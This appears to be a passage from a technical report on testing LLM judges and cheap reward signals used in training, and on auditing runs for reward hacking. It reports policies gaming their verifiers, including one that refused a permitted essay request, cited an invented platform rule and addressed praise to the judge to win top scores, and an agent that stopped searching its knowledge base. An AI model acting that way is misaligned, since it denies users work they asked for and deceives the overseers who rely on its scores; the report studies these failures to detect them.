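Another way to test a judge is to add errors to a correct text, so that nobody has to find them. Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a correct answer of a few sentences. A language model paraphrased each answer and then altered more and more of its facts in four stages. In an answer about the Fourth of July, for example, the first stage changed the date of the Declaration of Independence to August 5, 1776, and the last replaced Britain with Spain as the country the colonies broke away from. A good judge should score each of the five versions lower than the one before.

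Six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters read the correct answer and gave each version an overall score. Gharsallah and colleagues compared these models with methods that split each version into claims and check each claim against the correct answer. RAGAS, a widely used tool, uses a language model for both steps. A cheaper variant uses a language model to split the text and a small entailment model to check the claims. The table reports Kendall's tau, which considers only the order of the versions, so −1 would mean that versions with more errors always received lower scores.

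| Method | Language model | Correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | Prometheus 2, 7B (lowest of six) | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Overall score | Llama 3.3, 70B (highest of six) | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Claims and entailment model | Llama 3.3, 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claims and entailment model | Gemma 3, 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

The most useful comparison is between the two rows for Llama 3.3, which did better when it only split the text into claims for a small checker than when it scored the whole answer. A model one sixth of its size did about as well at splitting the text. All the methods use a language model somewhere, so the result is evidence against asking for one overall score, and mildly in favour of counting claims as VeriScore does.

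The study appeared in September 2026, but its experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper and include no large commercial judge, so current models may do much better. The later stages also change most of the important facts, whereas two rollouts may differ by a single date. The planted errors are only roughly graded. In a blind comparison of 80 altered answers, the model's errors met Gharsallah and colleagues' threshold for being no worse than an expert's. However, the two evaluators rated most pairs as equally good and agreed barely more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.11).

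The result still matters for anyone who treats a judge as an oracle. If a developer had used Llama's overall scores as the oracle and the version with Gemma as the signal being checked, the signal would have been more accurate than the oracle on this test. The developer would have counted their disagreements as the signal's errors, although the judge was wrong more often. A judge should therefore pass a test with known errors before it is used to accept or reject a signal. Developers can build this test from the policy's own responses. Changing 1938 to 1936 in a correct Torvask biography leaves its length and style intact, so the test isolates the ability to detect factual errors, which a reward needs.

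### When the signal and the check read the same text

A score can also agree with the labels used to check it because both rely on the same evidence. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) examines a score for detecting when one of two models refuses a request and the other doesn't. The score measures how much the first 50 characters of the two responses differ. Against a cheap check that looks for refusal phrases in those same 50 characters, it has an AUC of 0.985. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Against the verdicts of a judge that read the complete responses, the AUC is 0.592.

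The openings explain much of the difference. When asked how to steal a car, one model began "I cannot provide instructions" and the other "Here's a thinking process", but both refused. The score and the phrase search made the same mistake because both relied on the same few opening words. Weon and Kang use this case only as an illustration, since people can disagree about what counts as a refusal.

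A cleaner test used HotpotQA, a set of questions with known answers, and varied only how much of the text the score and the cheap label could read. When both could read 50 characters, the score's AUC against correctness was 0.513, no better than chance, but its AUC against the cheap label was 0.184 higher. At 120 characters or more, the gap was at most 0.045. Checked only against the cheap label, the 50-character version of the score would have looked the best validated, even though it did not measure correctness.

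Weon and Kang applied their audit to twenty cases and could not reach a verdict on thirteen, so they have shown that the problem exists but not how common it is. None of the cases involves counting factual errors, but by analogy, a cheap signal and a judge that read the same ten search results will both reject the claim that Torvask rowed for her university. VeriFastScore correlated with VeriScore at 0.87 when it read the search results that VeriScore had used and at 0.80 when it ran its own searches, although the two figures come from partly different test sets.

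Weon and Kang address this by applying the cheap label to text that was not used to compute the score. For factual claims, the equivalent would be for the judge to run a new search or use a different source, and for some human annotators to look facts up themselves. In the audit of VeriScore, the annotators read the same search results as the judge, so they could not have noticed what was missing from those results.

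### Using a few human labels to correct many judge labels

Human labels are the most expensive part of the test. Chen and colleagues did without them because of the cost, and acknowledge that their model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. *Prediction-powered inference*, published by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues in 2023, makes better use of a small number of human labels. The judge labels a large sample, people label a small one that the judge also labels, and comparing the two sets of labels on the small sample gives an estimate of the judge's average error.

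With p for the share of claims that the judge calls unsupported in the large sample, and m claims in the small one, the corrected share is

θ = p − (1/m) · Σ (judge's label − human label),

where a label is 1 for unsupported and 0 for supported. Suppose the judge calls 45% of 10,000 claims unsupported. People check 300 others, chosen at random. In 42 cases the judge has rejected a claim that they accept, and in 6 it has accepted one that they reject. The average difference is (42 − 6)/300 = 0.12, so the corrected share is 33%.

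*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for samples of any size and gives its variance. For the example, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points from the 300 human labels alone. Adding the 10,000 judge labels therefore reduced the margin about as much as adding 130 human labels would have. The gain is modest because this judge disagrees with people on 16% of claims. If it disagreed on only 4%, equally often in each direction, the margin would fall to about 2.4 points.

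The same correction works for any average, including the within-prompt measure. The developer can calculate how often the signal ranks two responses in the same order as the judge across thousands of pairs, then correct that figure using a few hundred pairs that people have also ranked. This extends the method, and labeling a pair costs more than labeling a claim.

The small sample must be random. Amatya and colleagues deliberately audited equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so a developer would have to reweight those labels before using them this way. The method also corrects only averages, not individual rewards, because it can show that a judge overstates errors by 12 points but not which claims the judge got wrong.

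### How large the test has to be

If a judge agrees with people on 84% of 300 independent claims, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16 / 300) ≈ 0.04,

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 88%. A signal that scored 86% on the same number of claims would not be clearly better. The VeriScore audit's 84% rests on the 203 claims where both annotators agreed, which widens the margin to 5 points.

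Claims from the same response are not independent, because they share a subject and often the same search results. The 401 claims in the manual check of VeriFastScore came from only 21 responses, about 19 each. If verdict errors within a response correlate at just 0.1, the 401 claims provide about as much information as 143 independent ones. The margin of error around the 8.5% error rate then grows from 2.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

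The precision of the within-prompt measure depends on the number of prompts. With 2,000 responses, a developer can test 500 prompts with four responses each. Random guessing would then put about 50% of the pairs in the right order, plus or minus 2 points, so a signal that scored 55% would be clearly better than guessing. With 50 prompts, the margin grows to nearly 7 points, and a score of 55% could be due to chance.

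There is no accepted standard for the pass mark, so developers have to use their judgement. The judge's consistency limits how well any signal can correlate with it. VeriScore often extracts different claims when it runs twice on the same response, and a signal can't predict that randomness. If two runs of a judge correlate at 0.5 within prompts, even a perfect signal would correlate with one run at only √0.5, or 0.71. Averaging two runs raises the limit to 0.82. Running the judge twice on the test sample is therefore worth the money, and it also lets the developer estimate the limit and compare the signal with it.

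The pass mark should apply to the lower end of the confidence interval, so that a lucky result on a small sample doesn't get through. The check should also allow an undecided result. Weon and Kang call a score no better than chance only if its whole interval lies close to 0.5. An interval from 0.45 to 0.65 includes 0.5 but also includes values that would make the signal useful, so the sensible response is to test more prompts.

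## Does the check still hold once training has begun?

A developer tests a cheap signal on responses from the untrained policy. Training then changes the responses, favouring those the signal rates too highly. Suppose that 1% of a policy's biographies are pages of true remarks about the person's profession in general, and that the signal gives these pages 0.9 and every other answer 0.5. A test on 2,000 responses would contain only about 20 such pages, which are easy to overlook.

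When training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, the best possible policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The share of useless pages becomes

0.01 · e^(0.9/β) / (0.01 · e^(0.9/β) + 0.99 · e^(0.5/β)),

which is 36% for β = 0.1 and 97% for β = 0.05. The signal works exactly as it did in the test, but a rare mistake now affects most of the responses.

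A signal's correlation with the judge's scores can also fall when the policy isn't exploiting the signal. As training removes the worst answers, the rollouts for each prompt become more alike. Suppose the signal equals the judge's score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the judge's scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.20, the correlation within that prompt is 0.20 / √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.80. If their standard deviation shrinks to 0.05, the correlation falls to 0.32, and most of the variation in the reward is noise.

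*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) studied this problem by using labels from a "gold" model to train proxy models, which then supplied the reward. As the policy's training continued, the proxy's scores kept rising while the gold model's scores began to fall. In this report's terms, the gold model was a *held-out judge*, which plays no part in the reward and only checks the policy.

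### The exploitation rate

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) followed several runs from the test before training to the end of training. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet. A language model, the verifier, marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share met. The held-out judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

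Before training, the candidate verifiers marked the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. Mahmoud and colleagues compared these marks with the panel's majority vote and chose a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then used each verifier to supply the reward when training the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B, in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

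E = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N,

where w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 for a new credit and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. If the verifier grants 200 new credits of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects 78, the rate is 39%.

| Verifier | Agreement before training: medicine | Agreement before training: science | Exploitation rate: medicine | Exploitation rate: science |
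|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain. Larger policies did not prevent the exploitation. With 14 or 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate under GPT-4o-mini also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

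The test before training could have predicted what share of GPT-4o-mini's credits would be wrong when training began. The model wrongly credited 10.3% of all the medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. If the untrained responses met about 30% of the criteria, which fits other figures in the paper, then it credited about 33.5% of them (30 − 6.8 + 10.3), and about 31% of those credits (10.3 / 33.5) were wrong. Agreement was still 83% because most criteria were unmet and easy to reject. But no test on untrained responses could have shown the later rise in the share of wrong credits.

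Part of that rise may occur because the policy is improving more slowly. A verifier that makes random mistakes grants some wrong new credits at every check. If it grants 40 of these and 60 for real improvements, 40% of the new credits are wrong. If the policy later adds only 20 real improvements, the share rises to 67%, although the verifier makes no more mistakes than before. But random mistakes at a constant rate would not raise the reward, and the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. The policy was therefore learning to produce responses that GPT-4o-mini overrated.

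### Why a stronger verifier didn't end the hacking

GPT-OSS-120B granted about a seventh as many wrong credits as GPT-4o-mini, but the errors were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Across all runs, 36% of the wrong credits went to responses that met only part of a criterion. For example, a verifier might credit a biography for giving Elin Torvask's date and place of birth when it gives only the year. In another 35%, the verifier treated something unstated as stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the exact claim. The instructions already required verifiers to check that a response met every part of a criterion, so stricter wording may not help much.

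Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the panel's errors. When compared with about 3,200 medical judgements by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro-F1 score (which averages accuracy in finding met and unmet criteria) of 80.2, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. GPT-OSS-120B was about as close to the experts as the panel members were, so some of the credits counted in the 15–21% exploitation rate may have been correct.

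The rubrics caused a second problem, which better verification could not solve. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after the medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel of three models judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4%. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

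About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% penalized errors or other faults. The trained policy's answers were 2.8 times as long, with more claims and more false ones. The evidence that the rubrics caused this is correlational, and each setting had only one training run. The judge working without a rubric was also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That instruction favours the untrained policy, although it is reasonable for anyone who cares about factual errors.

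A reward based on factual precision penalizes false claims directly, so it should suffer less from this problem. It still doesn't measure relevance or usefulness, which is why Meta's precision reward led to filler. A developer who checks the trained model only by counting claims more accurately would also miss this loss of quality.

### How refusals earned top marks

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used Gao's design with current models. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, then used these models as judges to train policies. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first.

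Policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually earned close to the maximum reward, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With the best reasoning judges, both the reward and the gold judge's scores rose. A developer who looked only at the gold judge's scores would have considered these runs a success.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers from one of the successful policies, a Llama 3.1 8B model, and found that it consistently used the same strategy. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, for example, the policy refused and wrote that the platform's rules forbade it to write essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a comment praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge accepted the invented rule and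 concluded that the answer deserved a 9.

The gold judge's instructions already included safeguards against such tricks, because similar ones had appeared in earlier experiments. Further changes aimed at this trick also failed. The trick also worked on a different judge with a different task. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares two answers to the same request, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

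Agreement before training did not predict any of this. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance (Krippendorff's alpha):

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell by the end |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | fell by the end |
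| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 86.0 | fell by the end |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

The two judges in the last rows were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They probably learned its weaknesses too, so a policy that exploited them also exploited the gold judge. The same risk applies to any signal trained on a judge's labels, such as Goodfire's probes or VeriFastScore. The more closely the signal imitates the judge, the weaker a high score from that judge is as evidence that the trained policy is good. Meta's evaluation has a milder form of this weakness, because it used the original VeriScore to score a policy trained with the faster version.

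A second judge may not be independent of the first. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, and the results don't show whether a judge from another developer would have accepted the invented rules. A person reading a few answers would have noticed the problem, and a program that counted refusals would have detected it.

This trick would work badly against a claim counter. A refusal contains no supported claims, so Meta's precision term would be 0. A judge that checks each extracted claim separately also doesn't receive the policy's praise for its own answer. A judge that reads the whole response, as in Binary RAR, is more exposed to text written to influence it.

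### A similarity score that held up

The most favourable result comes from *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to read a heart patient's intensive-care record and list five diagnoses with reasons. During training, a program turned each diagnosis into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared that list with those for the recorded diagnoses. It counted a diagnosis as correct if the similarity exceeded 0.80. A language model then judged the same pairs.

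The judge confirmed 98.0% of the 24,896 pairs that the similarity measure accepted as matches from trained models, and 97.2% of the 38,629 from untrained models. Training had therefore not taught the models to exploit the measure. Only 145 of the trained models' pairs were false matches, and these were near misses, such as a left bundle-branch block where the record also mentioned an atrioventricular block.

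The measure avoided false credit by being strict, recognizing only 58.0% of the matches that the judge accepted. It credited about 7,250 of the trained models' pairs and missed about 5,100 correct ones, as estimated from the published rates. A reward like this gives models little incentive to cheat, but it also favours answers worded like the record.

Matching diagnoses is much easier than checking the claims in a biography. A diagnosis is a short phrase, and the record supplies a list of correct answers. The policy can hardly earn credit without naming something close to one of them, and adding more text doesn't help. A biography usually has no such list, and similarity in meaning is a poor test of whether its details are correct. "The Skarvholm lighthouse opened in 1936" and "The Skarvholm lighthouse opened in 1938" are nearly identical sentences, but one is false.

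The second part of the reward was closer to factual checking, and there the evidence is weaker. An entailment model scored how well the patient's record and any retrieved documents supported the reasons for each diagnosis. Tamo and colleagues later scored the results again with a different entailment model. All five policies still improved, but by less:

| Change after training | Model used in the reward | Second model |
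|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that were correct and supported | +5.3 to +29.8 points | +1.0 to +16.0 points |
| Diagnoses that were wrong and contradicted | −1.5 to −13.4 points | −0.3 to −1.8 points |

The paper attributes the smaller gains to the second model's lack of medical training. The policies may also have adapted to the model used in the reward. This comparison can't separate the two explanations, but scoring the untrained and trained policies with several medical checkers would help.

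### A customer-support agent with several checks

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) combined more kinds of checks than the other three studies. It trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer customers' questions about a company's referral programme by searching a knowledge base and customer records. GPT-5.5 judged the rollouts during training. The main part of the reward combined the share of claims that the retrieved evidence supported with how fully the model covered verified claims from human operators' replies.

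The offline judge was also GPT-5.5, but it had a different task. It read the whole answer and flagged unsupported statements, distortions of the evidence and violations of the company's rules. It flagged 8.6% of the trained agent's answers, compared with 13.6% for a model trained to imitate GPT-5.5. Because the same model supplied the reward and the test, Stoianov and colleagues repeated the test with three others:

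| Offline judge | Reward-trained agent: flagged | Imitation-trained model: flagged | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.6% | 13.6% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5% | 14.5% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.7% | 5.2% | 67% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 4.5% | 67% |

The agent did better under every judge, and the two judges from other developers found a larger relative reduction in flagged answers, of about two thirds. This makes it unlikely that the agent had merely learned GPT-5.5's preferences. The absolute rates are much less certain, since one judge flagged nearly six times as many of the agent's answers as another.

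The team also tracked what the agent did. In early runs, it almost stopped searching the knowledge base and answered from memorized patterns. The team could have detected a problem from the hallucination rate alone, but the number of searches let them identify it. A small bonus for retrieving the relevant sections reduced the hallucination rate from 32.5% to 26.7%, although the agent also answered fewer requests. Doubling the bonus raised the rate to 30.7%, possibly because a larger bonus lets the agent reach the maximum reward with less accurate answers.

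Another experiment shows that a carefully validated signal can still measure the wrong thing. One version of the reward gave higher scores to answers that followed the structure and tone of good operator replies. A judge calibrated on 1,500 human comparisons preferred answers from the agent trained with this reward 74.2% of the time, excluding ties. With real customers, however, that agent closed only 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the final agent.

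Human assessors provided the strongest check. They reviewed 800 conversations per model without knowing which model had written the answers, and found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final agent's answers and 5.0% of the imitation-trained model's. This improvement came with a drop in how often the agent addressed the customer's need, from 80.4% of cases for the imitation-trained model to 71.5% for the final agent, according to the offline judge.

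### Auditing a run while it trains

No study has tested a complete routine for auditing a cheap factual reward, but these four studies suggest one. At regular intervals, the developer samples new responses from the current policy to a fixed set of prompts kept out of training. Both the cheap signal and a held-out judge score the responses. The judge should come from a different model family than the policy, the signal and any model that produced the signal's training labels, and it should run its own searches.

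For some prompts, the developer should sample several responses and repeat the within-prompt comparison from the test before training. A few other measurements cost almost nothing by comparison:

| What to track | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Supported and unsupported claims per response | The share of supported claims rises only because the answers shrink |
| Length and relevance | Answers grow, but less of the text addresses the question |
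| Refusals and requests for clarification | The policy avoids questions that it used to answer correctly |
| Searches, if the policy can search | The policy answers without looking anything up |
| Scores from a second held-out judge | One judge reports a large gain and the other reports none |
| A few dozen answers read by a person | Text addressed to the judge, invented rules or repeated phrases |

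Mahmoud and colleagues checked 300 prompts every 25 steps. At the prices used earlier, judging 300 responses with VeriScore would cost about $390. A run of 413 steps, like the one at Baidu, would need 16 checks, costing about $6,200 in total. Using VeriScore as the reward throughout would cost $271,000.

The obvious rule is to stop when the reward keeps rising but the held-out score doesn't. Waiting for the held-out score to fall can take too long. If the change in score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.20 across prompts, a check with 300 prompts has a 95% margin of error of

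1.96 × 0.20 / √300 ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. The weak-verifier run lost only 1.5 points on HealthBench between steps 200 and 450, so a check of this size could easily have missed the whole decline. A developer can instead stop after several checks in a row without a new best score, and go back to the best checkpoint. Since the best of 16 noisy scores is probably a lucky one, the final result should come from new prompts. Stoianov and colleagues did this with 500 conversations recorded two weeks later, and the agent kept its lead, with 7.1% of answers flagged compared with 11.2%.

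Where rubrics exist, a cheaper warning is available between checks. Mahmoud and colleagues let the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how probable the same policy found those answers with and without the rubric. The *self-internalization gap* is

Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it).

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, the answers it would write if it saw it. In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the score's own peak. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it could not be used to detect a fall in the panel's score. The method needs no judge, but it does need a rubric to put in the instructions, and a reward based only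 on precision has none. A checklist of verified facts, like Baidu's, might work instead, though nobody has tested this.

When the signal and the held-out judge start to disagree, the developer can retrain the signal on human labels of the disputed responses. The developer then has to repeat the original test, because the retrained signal will score responses that the test didn't include.
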